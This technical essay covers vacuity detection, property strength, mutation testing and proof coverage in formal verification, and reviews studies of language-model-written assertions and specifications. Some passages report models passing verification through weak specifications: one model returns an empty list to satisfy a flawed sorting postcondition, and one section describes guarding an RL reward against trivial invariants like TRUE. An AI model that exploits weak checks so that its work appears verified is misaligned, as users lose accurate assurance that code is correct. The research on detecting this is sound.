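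The arbiter satisfies G(r1 → F g1) non-vacuously under two assumptions from the earlier discussion of fairness: client 0 always pauses again eventually, and client 1 keeps requesting until it has a grant. Replacing F g1 by false gives G ¬r1, and this time the check fails. One possible counterexample is:

| Step | r0 | r1 | g0 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
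| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| every later step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both clients request at step 0, client 0 wins, and client 1 gets its grant at step 2. The run also violates G F g1, which is the property with r1 replaced by true, because the grants stop after step 3. The run therefore shows that both the request and the grant matter.

In the witness, client 1 has a grant at steps 2 and 3, although it may have wanted only one. It was still requesting when the first grant arrived, as the second assumption requires, and the arbiter treated this as a new request. The property does not address the extra grant, but someone who knows the requirement can decide whether it matters.

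### Vacuity checks in industrial use

The checks have a price, since every replacement needs another run of the model checker. Armoni, Fix and colleagues, in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, timed them on seven properties from Intel processor designs. The cost varied widely:

| Property | Stronger formulas | Checking the property (seconds) | Checking all stronger formulas (seconds) |
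|---|---|---|---|
| check internal sig | 5 | 1,936 | 2,051 |
| new code | 31 | 1,265 | 1,765 |
| nested start | 22 | 737 | 11,017 |
| directive | 4 | 611 | 16,132 |
| pilot session | 129 | 5,429 | timed out after 67,126 |

The number of formulas is a poor guide to how much time they add. Thirty-one formulas added less than half an hour to checking one property, while four added almost four and a half hours to checking another.

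Bounded model checking can make these checks faster, because engineers expect the stronger formulas to fail and a bounded search is good at finding failures. For the "directive" property, Intel's bounded checker refuted all four formulas in 25 seconds. When a formula passes, however, a bounded search can run on without an answer, and the team has to use the slower tool. The team can also skip some checks. If a subformula has no effect, neither do its parts, and for certain operators, checking the whole subformula also shows whether its immediate parts have an effect.

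Armoni and colleagues found vacuity checks most effective when engineers had simplified a model or added assumptions to make it small enough to check, and had removed something important in the process. In one of their examples, a wrong environment assumption held a signal constant, so the trigger of a property never occurred. The report named the whole expression that had no effect, which made it much easier to understand than an equally correct report about a single signal deep inside that expression. They therefore recommend testing large subformulas as well as individual signals, even though testing the signals alone would be enough to tell whether a property holds vacuously.

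### Trace, bisimulation and inherent vacuity

Replacing a subformula with true or false correctly tests whether it matters when it has a single polarity, but not when it occurs with both. Suppose client 0 requests at every step, so the arbiter satisfies G(r0 → X r0), meaning that once client 0 requests, it keeps requesting. Replacing both occurrences of r0 with true, or both with false, produces a formula that can't fail. The test would therefore wrongly classify r0 as irrelevant, even though the original property would fail if r0 were 1 at one step and 0 at the next.

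Armoni and colleagues test whether a signal r0 affects a formula by replacing every occurrence of it with a new signal x, which may have any value at any step. If the formula passes however x behaves, r0 has no effect, which they call trace vacuity. For example, r0 does affect G(r0 → X r0), because G(x → X x) fails as soon as x goes from 1 to 0. It has no effect on G(r0 → r0), because G(x → x) can't fail. Testing the two occurrences in G(r0 → r0) separately would miss this. Replacing the first with true gives G r0, and replacing the second with false gives G ¬r0, both of which fail on an arbiter with unrestricted requests.

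Single occurrences of a signal are still worth testing. If client 0 requests at every step, replacing only the first r0 in G(r0 → X r0) by true gives G X r0, which passes. The trigger therefore doesn't affect whether the property holds, even though the signal r0 does. Armoni and colleagues say that a thorough tool should run both kinds of check and let the user decide which alerts to ignore.

Trace vacuity also corrects a flaw in the original definition, under which adding an unrelated signal to the model could change the result. In a model whose only signal, p, is always 1, every LTL formula is either true at every step or false at every step. G(ξ → X ξ) therefore passes for every available ξ, and G(p → X p) counts as vacuous. Adding a signal q that is 1 at first and 0 afterwards makes the property non-vacuous even though p behaves as before, because replacing p with q gives G(q → X q),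 which fails. Under trace vacuity, p affects the property in both models.

Vacuity is harder to define in branching-time logics such as CTL and CTL*, which can describe the choices open to a system at each state. In these logics, A means "on every path from here", so the formula AX p ∨ AX ¬p is true when p has the same value in all possible next states. If a state has only one successor, the formula holds there whatever value x takes in place of p, so p seems to have no effect. If the engineer models that successor as two identical copies, the system behaves as before, but x can now be 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, and the formula with x in place of p fails. Gurfinkel and Chechik's remedy is bisimulation vacuity, which gives the same verdict for all bisimilar models, meaning models whose behaviours match at every step and every choice. For LTL it coincides with trace vacuity, so the verdicts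 on the arbiter's properties do not change.

All these checks need a model. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, examine the property alone. A formula is inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a version in which a free signal x replaces some subformula. Their example is a pair of demands:

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

One half of the formula applies when the system is busy and the other when it is not, so together they amount to G F grant, and "busy" has no effect. A formula is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. To detect this, a tool looks for a trace that satisfies the original formula but violates the version with x. If there is no such trace, the two versions are equivalent and the formula is inherently vacuous.

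This check needs no code, so a team can run it on AI-written properties before any implementation exists. It would not flag G(r1 → F g1), which constrains any arbiter whose clients make requests. It would flag the combination of assumption and property, G ¬r1 → G(r1 → F g1), because no system could violate that formula, whatever replaced F g1. Testing properties together with their assumptions therefore catches some contradictions that testing either one alone would miss.

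| Definition | What it detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by true or false | A single occurrence with no effect in this model | One ordinary check per occurrence |
| Trace vacuity | A repeated subformula with no effect in this model | One ordinary check per subformula, with one extra signal |
| Bisimulation vacuity | The same for branching-time properties, however the model is drawn | Exponential time for CTL and doubly exponential for CTL* in general; an ordinary check for passing formulas that use only A |
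| Inherent vacuity | A subformula with no effect in any system that satisfies the property | Memory polynomial in the formula's length; doubly exponential time for open systems, which must cope with any input |

### Vacuous assertions from language models

Hardware engineers usually write temporal properties as assertions in SystemVerilog, the standard language for checking hardware designs. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) counted the vacuous assertions that two language-model frameworks, AssertionForge and SANGAM, produced for two designs, i2c and GA_68. AssertionForge organises the written specification, with some help from the design code, into a graph of signals and their relations. SANGAM searches through successive revisions of its assertions and repairs them using the formal tool's logs. Formal coverage, in the last column, is a tool's estimate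 of how thoroughly the assertions check the design.

| Design | Framework | Assertions | Vacuous | Share | Formal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 | 29.38% | 85.87% |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 | 22.65% | 73.42% |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 | 21.66% | 73.52% |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 | 35.88% | 70.33% |

The highest share does not match the counts given for it, since 75 of 224 is 33.5%. Either way, between a fifth and just over a third of the assertions were vacuous.

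These shares are close to the 20% from IBM, but the figures are not a fair comparison between people and language models, because Mali and Karfa divide by all generated assertions, including those that failed. The vacuous share among passing assertions must be higher unless every assertion passed. On another design, a serial interface, most did not pass. Only 107 of SANGAM's 276 assertions and 27 of AssertionForge's 253 were proven.

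Mali and Karfa trace the problem largely to signal names. A language model working from a written specification may put a signal in the trigger that the design code does not contain. If nothing in the design can make the trigger true, the assertion passes without testing anything. In a smaller experiment on a four-bit adder, four of 20 assertions used a signal called tmp that occurred only in the written specification. One of them required that either tmp is 0 or the lowest bit of the sum is the opposite of the correct value. This assertion passes as long as tmp stays at 0, although its second condition is wrong for every input. Its label begins with "vacuous_wrong", so its writer may have meant it as an illustration.

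They do not count how many of the 244 vacuous assertions in the main experiment had this cause. They argue that the vacuous assertions inflated the coverage scores but give no scores without them, so the size of the effect is unknown. The results show that a set of assertions can score above 85% on formal coverage even when more than a quarter are vacuous.

To prevent vacuous assertions, Mali and Karfa propose giving the language model a list of the signals in the design and forbidding all others. They would then map any remaining unknown name to the closest valid signal. The list is a sensible precaution, but the automatic matching is riskier because a wrong match turns a vacuous assertion into one that checks the wrong signal. They also recommend reporting the share of passes that are vacuous alongside coverage. Commercial tools such as Cadence's JasperGold already mark these passes.

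### Asking the model or running the tool

Another approach is to ask a language model whether the properties it wrote are vacuous. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for chip security properties, which it writes mainly with GPT-4o. The model is given nine theorems from the vacuity literature as "rules" and judges whether each property is vacuous. Those it judges non-vacuous become SystemVerilog assertions, which JasperGold then checks.

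Most of the nine theorems are unsuitable as rules. The first is useful: a subformula has no effect if the system gives the same answer whether it is replaced with true or false. But applying this theorem takes two runs of a model checker. Five of the others concern only the time or memory that certain problems require, so a property can't pass or fail them. The instructions are also inconsistent. In the paper, a property that violates one of the theorems is vacuous, but under the prompt's instructions, a property must fail at least one of the conditions to be non-vacuous.

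Of the 377 properties that Ankireddy and colleagues had classed as correct across eight designs, the system discarded 20 as vacuous and kept 357. They report no comparison of these verdicts with a tool's, so the numbers of missed cases and false alarms are unknown. A language model's verdict is weak evidence of vacuity, as their own example shows. The property describes how a counter decreases when its value is above 1, and they call it "potentially vacuous" because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. Whether it is stuck depends on which states the design can reach, and a model checker can settle that by searching for a state in which the counter exceeds 1. A newer language model might guess right more often, and a quick guess could save some verification runs, but the search's answer doesn't depend on how well a language model interprets the design.

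*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple automated vacuity check for preconditions and postconditions rather than temporal logic. The system writes contracts for unsafe Rust functions, which can bypass some of the compiler's memory checks, and verifies them with Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust. A vacuous pass here typically comes from contradictory preconditions, which no input can satisfy.

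After a successful proof, KaPilot adds the postcondition "false" and runs Kani again. No execution that returns can satisfy "false", so the new proof should fail. If it succeeds, no execution within the bound meets the preconditions and reaches the end of the function, so the first proof was vacuous. This is a form of Kupferman and Vardi's replacement. The postcondition can be written in temporal logic as G(returned → condition), and replacing the condition with false gives G ¬returned.

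The test applies only to the contract as a whole. A contract passes if one permitted input leads to a return, so the test doesn't detect a precondition that excludes every other input. It also doesn't detect a postcondition that can't be false, such as "the result is at least 0" for a type with no negative values. Replacing each part of the postcondition separately would detect the second fault but would require more runs.

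Wang and colleagues compared KaPilot's output with contracts that human experts had written for 54 functions in the Rust standard library. Two of the researchers independently graded each verified contract. A good contract needed a precondition no stricter than the experts' and a postcondition no weaker. KaPilot produced a contract that Kani could verify for 88.9% of the functions, but a good one for only 57.4%. For 17 functions, the contract passed verification but had too strict a precondition, too weak a postcondition, or some other difference from the experts' version.

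## Properties too weak to exclude a wrong program

A vacuity check shows whether each part of a property affects the result on the program being checked, but not which other programs would pass. The property G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) passes on the starving arbiter, and both grants affect the result, yet client 1 still starves. A property this weak holds for wrong programs as well as the intended one.

### Strength as implication

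Hillel Wayne, who teaches and consults on formal methods, defines the strength of a property by implication in *Some tests are stronger than others* (2023), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things. A property P is at least as strong as Q if P → Q, meaning that every program that satisfies P also satisfies Q. If Q does not also imply P, a bug can break P without breaking Q, but any bug that breaks Q also breaks P. For example, add(1, 2) = 3 implies add(1, 2) > 1, which in turn implies that the call raises no error. The weakest property is "true", which every program satisfies.

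Weak properties are still useful because a narrow property that fails helps an engineer locate the error. But once a strong property has passed, the weaker ones that follow from it add no evidence that the program is correct.

Often neither of two properties implies the other. The arbiter's three properties give these results on four designs:

| Arbiter | G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) | G(r0 → F g0) | G(r1 → F g1) |
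|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives a grant | passes | fails | fails |
| Always prefers client 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| Gives both grants at every step after the first | fails | passes | passes |
| Alternates the grants after the first step, whatever the requests | passes | passes | passes |

The alternating arbiter satisfies the whole specification without reading any requests. Whether it is wrong depends on the requirement. If clients can ignore a grant they did not ask for, the design may be acceptable. If an unrequested grant ties up the memory bus, the specification is too weak and needs an additional property that allows a grant only after a request.

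Assumptions also weaken a property, because A → P requires less than P. Wayne gives the example of mergesort in another issue of Computer Things. Nobody can prove that it always returns a sorted list, because someone could kick the computer before it finishes. Engineers instead prove that if the program returns, the list is sorted.

A contract can also be too weak because its precondition excludes too many inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows a contract that a language model wrote for a Java method. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition admits only the characters from "A" to "z" in the character table, which leaves out "+" and "~". The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter give some capital letter, and it allows any result for other inputs. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts the correct method, but a method that returned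 "Q" for every input would also satisfy the contract. The repair is to weaken the precondition, so that the contract covers more inputs, and to strengthen the postcondition. Both changes make the contract stronger.

### Properties that restate the model

In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), Wayne examined a software project with AI-written specifications. One of them, in the modelling language Alloy, concerns a network whose nodes import snapshots of data. Let P mean that the policy allows unsigned imports, and Q that the snapshot is signed. The specification defines canImport as P ∨ Q (∨ means "or") and then makes two assertions:

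- (¬P ∧ ¬Q) → ¬canImport
- Q → canImport

When the definition of canImport is written out, the two assertions become (¬P ∧ ¬Q) → ¬(P ∨ Q) and Q → (P ∨ Q), which are true whatever P and Q are. Wayne concludes that, at most, they check the definition. They check it only partly. If the definition were just Q, so that the policy made no difference, both assertions would still hold, because neither covers an unsigned snapshot under a policy that allows it. The file also fails to compile, so Wayne infers that nobody ever ran it.

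The project's TLA+ specification has a similar weakness in a temporal property. The action GadgetPayload sets gadgetDetected to true and decision to "block" in the same step. The invariant NoExploitAllowed requires decision to be "block" whenever gadgetDetected is true, which repeats what the action has just done. The invariant could fail if another action changed decision but not gadgetDetected. But it does not establish that the system detects every harmful payload, or that a blocked payload is kept out of the system.

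Wayne calls such properties "obvious". They fail when someone has forgotten a guard condition or an update to a variable. "Subtle" properties fail because of concurrency, nondeterminism or bad behaviour spread over several steps, and he thinks these properties are what make formal methods worth using. Among the arbiter's properties, G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) is obvious and G(r1 → F g1) is subtle. Wayne reports seeing the problem in almost every AI-written specification he reads, though this is an expert's impression and he gives no count.

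Tools can filter out the weakest properties. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write TLA+, using results from the TLC model checker as the reward. If passing TLC were enough, the model could earn the reward on every task with an invariant such as TypeOK == TRUE. So they made a small change to each invariant that passed, such as turning = into ≠ or replacing a constant, and ran TLC again. An invariant could get the top grade only if its altered version failed. For a counter with upper bound N, the invariant count ∈ 0..N qualifies because TLC rejects count ∈ 1..N.

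This step rules out only tautologies that survive alteration, as TRUE does, though Spencer and colleagues write that it rules out tautologies "by construction". Wayne's example Q → canImport would reach the top grade in a TLA+ model, because the altered version, ¬Q → canImport, fails for an unsigned snapshot under a strict policy. NoExploitAllowed would also qualify, since it fails when = is changed to ≠. So would count ∈ 0..N on a broken counter that never leaves 0. On 30 held-out tasks, the final model produced nine specifications that passed TLC, and all nine reached the top grade. This suggests that the nine don't rely on invariants like TRUE, but it gives little indication of how many wrong designs their invariants would exclude.

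Liveness properties may be even harder for language models to write. Shortly before his post, Wayne and a client tried and failed to get Claude to write a good liveness property, or an action property, which constrains how the state may change in one step. Explicit instructions did not help. Wayne does not know whether the cause is a lack of training examples or the complexity of liveness. He does not name the version of Claude or give the prompts, so nobody can repeat the attempt.

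Wayne is cautious about how far his examples generalise. Cheng Huang, whom he describes as an expert specifier, used AI to write a specification with a much more demanding property, NoStaleStrictRead. It requires every logged read of a chunk of data to return a version at least as new as every version of that chunk committed earlier, so it relates events that may be many steps apart. Huang's skill might explain the result, as might the complete specification his system already had in another language, P. Wayne says he too can usually get more interesting properties from a language model than most of his clients can. He dates his observations to March 2026 and allows that they might be "laughably obsolete by June".

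Specula's results suggest that Wayne's criticism of safety properties no longer applies to the best tools, since many of the bugs it found in real software involved the kind of multi-step behaviour he calls subtle. The results are less informative about liveness. Specula wrote few liveness properties, but this could be because they take a lot of computation to check or because it has trouble writing them.

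### A sorting specification that the empty list satisfies

With ordinary functions, a weak postcondition can let a language model prove a useless program correct. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write code and proofs for many of them. In one task, written in Lean, the function should take a list of integers, remove the duplicates and sort the rest. The postcondition requires the result to be sorted and, for every x, requires:

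x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ input ∧ count of x in result = 1)

A language model submitted a function that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof that it met the specification. The specification requires the returned list to be sorted, and the empty list counts as sorted. It also requires an equivalence to hold for every x between x being in the list and a condition on how many times x occurs there. No x is in the empty list, and the condition is false when x occurs zero times, so both sides are false and the equivalence holds.

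The mistake is in the position of the count. The formula was presumably meant to require every input value to appear exactly once in the result. But it tests the count in the result, so if a value is missing, its count is 0 and both sides of the formula are false. Because the two sides match, the formula never forces any value into the result. It does exclude values that are not in the input and values that appear twice, so any sorted selection of distinct input values passes. The task's sample input has six distinct values, so 2⁶ = 64 different lists satisfy the postcondition, and only one of them is correct.

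A vacuity check would catch the empty-list program because the count is never 1, so the condition x ∈ input has no effect on whether the postcondition holds. The check would miss a wrong program that returns only the smallest input value, or the empty list if the input is empty, because every part of the postcondition matters for that program. One repair is to require x ∈ result ⇔ x ∈ input for every x, and separately that no value occurs twice in the result.

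The model broke no rules, because its task was to satisfy the formal specification. The benchmark hides its unit tests from the model and runs them afterwards. The test for this task requires [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], so the empty list fails. To estimate how common such problems are, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. One weak specification, for the convolution of two lists of numbers, constrains only the length of the output, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass.

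A single wrong logical symbol can also make a property too weak to exclude a wrong program. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return true exactly when its input is a sorted array, possibly rotated. A draft postcondition states "if the result is true, the array is sorted and possibly rotated". A program that always returns false satisfies it, and so does one that returns true only for sorted arrays that have not been rotated. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" excludes both programs.

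People write weak specifications too. The sorting task comes from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems with human-written reference specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited it with three AI agents and found arguably erroneous references in 80 problems. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Not all of these errors make a specification too weak, but Sosso and colleagues note that the references tend to restrict too little. They also report that automated tests by Feng and colleagues had flagged 18 of the problems, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak.

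The audit also gives some evidence about specifications written by AI. The agents wrote their own from the plain-language descriptions, and some differed from the reference because the description could reasonably be read both ways. With the simplest prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's version was stronger than the reference in 15 such cases and weaker in one, while GPT-5.4's was stronger in four and weaker in 12. Weakness therefore varies between models, although a permissive reference is easy to exceed. It also varies between attempts by the same model. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both weak and correct postconditions for one method in different attempts, and the method passed verification each time.

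### Verified programs without a postcondition

The method in that experiment was written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepts methods without a postcondition, which is equivalent to having the postcondition "true". It still proves, for example, that such a method terminates and never reads outside an array, but it doesn't check whether the result is right.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single figure for "verified" programs hides three separate questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether a postcondition refers to the separate specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement. In their example, a method should return the largest number in a list, and the specification file contains a predicate, MaxCorrect. If the method has no postcondition, Dafny accepts it however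 strict MaxCorrect is. If the postcondition names MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result be non-negative, a method that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.

They wrote a quick check that reads the code without running the verifier and passes a method if at least one of its postconditions names a predicate or function defined in the specification file. They applied the check to their reproduction of Li and colleagues' 2025 pipeline, in which a language model writes Dafny code for later translation into Python. The reproduction used Claude Opus 4.7 and three collections of short programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

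| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The rest of the programs that failed the check (3.4%) had a postcondition that did not refer to the specification.

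These figures are poor evidence about Claude's ability to write postconditions, because the reproduced prompt did not ask for any. Its worked example has a method without a postcondition and a main program with "expect" statements, which list expected results. Dafny assumes these statements hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Claude followed that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame how evaluations summarise such a pipeline, not the pipeline. They think the prompt plausibly explains the gap but did not run the comparison that would separate its effect from the model's ability.

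A missing reference doesn't prove that a postcondition is empty either. "The result equals 2 · x" completely specifies a function that doubles its input, but it fails the check if it names nothing from the specification file. A postcondition that mentions a predicate defined as "true" passes. The 3.4% may therefore include good postconditions, and the 1.9% may include useless ones.

On HumanEval, 94.2% of the programs without postconditions passed the standard tests, compared with 80.2% of those with postconditions. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so this does not show that writing postconditions makes code worse. Dafny's acceptance did not guarantee correct results. It accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, but only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 accepted programs failed them.

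The team's own pipeline, VCG, has separate agents for the specification, the code and the proof, and is meant to make each postcondition refer to the specification. In an early audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the check for these references. One component's only postcondition was that the result is at least 0, and its code returned 0. The 27% is stronger evidence than the 94.7% because VCG's design called for the references, but the team says that validating the estimate would require the original records.

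VCG now rejects components that fail the check. Vempaty and colleagues then ran the resulting Rust programs against hidden tests:

| Problems | Attempts | Fully verified programs | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

These failures may come from weak specifications, or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The team did not determine how many failures each cause explains. All the experiments used Claude Opus 4.7, so the rates may differ for other models.

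Hidden tests can also miss a weak specification, because correct code passes them even if its postcondition is weak. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's checks of the contract, which include running the postcondition on example outputs. Vempaty and colleagues don't say how many of the other 781 had a weak postcondition and how many had a problem with the precondition. If the postcondition is weak, a later change to the code could introduce a bug without making the proof fail.

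## Measuring the strength of properties with mutants and coverage

Some wrong programs satisfy a weak property, so one way to find weak properties is to write wrong programs and check whether any pass. Researchers have used this method to expose gaps in real verified systems. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a distributed system with a proof in Dafny. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature with a small patch, the proof still went through.

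Mutation testing automates this experiment. A tool makes many copies of the code, each with one deliberate fault, and the verifier checks the same properties on every copy.

### Four mutants of the arbiter

The procedure is simple:

1. Prove the properties on the original code.
2. Change one thing in the code, such as an operator, a constant or a signal name, and leave the properties alone.
3. Run the verifier again. If a property fails, it has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives.
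4. Repeat with other changes and calculate the share of mutants killed.

Suppose the arbiter's specification consists of G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) and G((r1 ∧ ¬r0) → X g1). The second property means that when only client 1 makes a request, it has a grant at the next step. Both properties pass on the original code, where next g0 = r0 and next g1 = r1 ∧ ¬r0. Four mutants give these results:

| Mutant | G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) | G((r1 ∧ ¬r0) → X g1) | Outcome |
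|---|---|---|---|
| next g1 = 0 | passes | fails | killed |
| next g0 = 0 | passes | passes | survives |
| next g1 = r1 | fails | passes | killed |
| next g0 = r0 ∨ r1 | fails | passes | killed |

The kill rate is three out of four, or 75%. The fourth mutant survives because neither property requires a grant for client 0, so an arbiter that ignores this client passes. Adding G(r0 → X g0) kills this mutant and raises the rate to 100%.

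That figure applies only to these four mutants. A fifth, next g0 = r0 ∨ ¬r1, gives client 0 a grant when nobody has asked for one, and it survives all three properties. As with the alternating arbiter, whether that is a fault can be determined only from the requirement.

The original arbiter also satisfies all three properties, although it still starves client 1. Together with the ban on simultaneous grants, the new property forces the arbiter to give client 0 priority whenever both clients request access, so an arbiter that takes turns would fail. Mutation testing checks the properties against variations of the existing code, so a property that requires the code's mistaken behavior can get a high score.

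### Which mutants count

Some mutants can't provide any evidence about the properties. If a change makes the arbiter refer to a signal r2 that doesn't exist, the tool rejects the code before checking anything. Such a mutant is invalid. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, leave invalid mutants out of what they call the effective kill rate:

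effective kill rate = killed / (total − invalid)

Equivalent mutants are harder to deal with. Replacing r1 by r1 ∨ r0 in the arbiter's second equation gives next g1 = (r1 ∨ r0) ∧ ¬r0. This has the same value as the original for every combination of requests, so no property that passes on the original can fail on this mutant. If we add it and the invalid mutant to the original four, the three properties have an effective kill rate of 4 / (6 − 1), or 80%, and even better properties could not raise it.

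The treatment of timeouts also affects the score. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' formula keeps them in the total, while *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) excludes them as inconclusive. If a tool makes 20 mutants, of which 12 are killed, three survive, two are invalid and three time out, the first method gives 67% (12/18) and the second 80% (12/15).

Amaral and colleagues used mutation to test preconditions and postconditions rather than temporal logic. Their tool makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny code, ten of them based on mistakes that developers had fixed in public projects. It generated 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants.

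They then picked 24 files at random and inspected the 284 surviving mutants in methods with postconditions. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 pointed to weak specifications, and 50 remained unclear. The 77 mutants came from only five weak specifications, so the number of survivors is a poor measure of how many specifications need work. One of the five was for a method that inserts a value into a binary search tree. Its postcondition required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value. Language models had written the other four programs.

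The inspection took one person eight hours. At that rate, inspecting all 11,035 surviving mutants in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to check new components as they write them, which would keep each batch small.

Silva and colleagues automate part of this work. Their tool runs the original program and each surviving mutant on the same generated inputs, aiming for 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition. If the outputs differ for any input, the mutant is not equivalent and the specification allows at least two results for that input. In one example, a method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. A mutant that always returns 0 passes verification, but for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns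 462. Running Dafny on the two programs and this input confirms the weakness.

The tool can also prove that a specification is strong, which Silva and colleagues define as allowing exactly one output for every permitted input. It generates a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies calls using only the method's contract, not its code, so a successful proof shows that the contract alone determines the output.

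Silva and colleagues certified the specifications of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks as strong or weak, 91.3% of them automatically. They certified 587 as strong and 3,323 as weak. These counts don't show that most specifications are weak in practice, because the larger benchmark was built by deliberately asking a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. But even among the specifications labelled strong in that benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% allowed more than one output.

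A specification should sometimes allow more than one output. If a function should return the position of any occurrence of a value in a list, its postcondition should accept every such position. The arbiter's requirement likewise does not prescribe who goes first, so a specification that permitted only one behaviour would reject almost every fair arbiter. A strong specification can also be wrong, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge, because the single output it permits may not be the one the user wanted. Someone still has to compare a surviving mutant with the requirement.

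Liveness properties leave even more freedom. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a form of mutation that flips one signal in one state of the model. A property "covers" that state if the flip makes the property fail. In the paper's example, a run with one request followed by three grants is checked against G(req → F grant). Removing any one grant leaves two others, so the property still holds and covers none of the three states, even though it needs at least one grant to hold.

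Chockler's alternative is to find the smallest number of other changes, k, that would make a given grant essential. The grant's degree of responsibility is then 1/(k + 1). Here two other grants have to be removed first, so each grant has a responsibility of 1/3. Changing the code can avoid the problem, since a mutant that never grants anything removes all three grants at once. But a mutant that only delays the grant would correctly survive, because the property sets no limit on the wait.

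### Logic connected to a property and logic needed for its proof

Coverage is another way to look for gaps, and it doesn't require creating faults. Hardware tools commonly report two kinds, which can give very different figures for the same properties. The cone of influence is all the logic that could affect the signals in a property. The proof core is a part of that cone sufficient to prove the property. *Formal verification coverage metrics for circuit design properties*, a patent from Cadence, the company behind JasperGold, uses these definitions and bases its coverage measure on the proof core.

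Suppose a large block of logic computes the arbiter's signal r1. The whole block is in the cone of influence of G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) because it can affect g1. But the proof doesn't depend on any of it, since the two grants exclude each other whatever value r1 takes. Cone-of-influence coverage would therefore include the block, but proof coverage would not.

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes a simple way to find a minimal core for a safety property. The tool treats the design's next-step rules as a list of constraints. It removes one, tries the proof again, and restores the constraint only if the proof fails. After it has tried every constraint, the remaining ones form a minimal core. Repeating the proof this often is slow, so the paper's main algorithm starts from the constraints that the solver used in the proof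 already found.

A design can have several minimal cores. If two signals are always 1 and the property requires only that at least one of them be 1, the rule for either signal is enough to prove it. Proof coverage can therefore depend on which proof a tool finds.

Proof coverage and mutation are related because a fault confined to logic outside the core cannot make the property fail. The property still follows from the core, which the fault leaves unchanged. In the arbiter, any mutant of the block that computes r1 would survive G ¬(g0 ∧ g1).

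The reverse is not true, as the mutant next g0 = 0 shows. The equations for g0 and g1 both belong to the core of G ¬(g0 ∧ g1), because if either signal could have any value, both grants might be 1 together. The arbiter's first two properties therefore cover both equations completely. They still miss the fault that cuts client 0 off, because the proof relies on g0 being 0 at certain times but never on it being 1.

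Mutation is a more direct test than coverage of whether properties catch errors. *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*, an industry conference paper, gives this as its reason for preferring mutation and calls the cone of influence too rough for a final decision on a design. Vacuous assertions can also inflate the coverage score.

Mutation requires a lot of computation because every mutant is a new verification problem. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* gives this as a reason to look for an alternative. *AssertGen* (2025), which tested a language-model system for writing hardware assertions, left out the largest design because its mutation tests would have taken more than 120 hours. Choosing mutants carefully can reduce the computation. Silva and colleagues selected a set of changes that produced 22.7% as many mutants as the full set on the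 methods used for the selection. On separate methods, these changes exposed 91.6% of the weak specifications.

### Using surviving mutants to strengthen assertions

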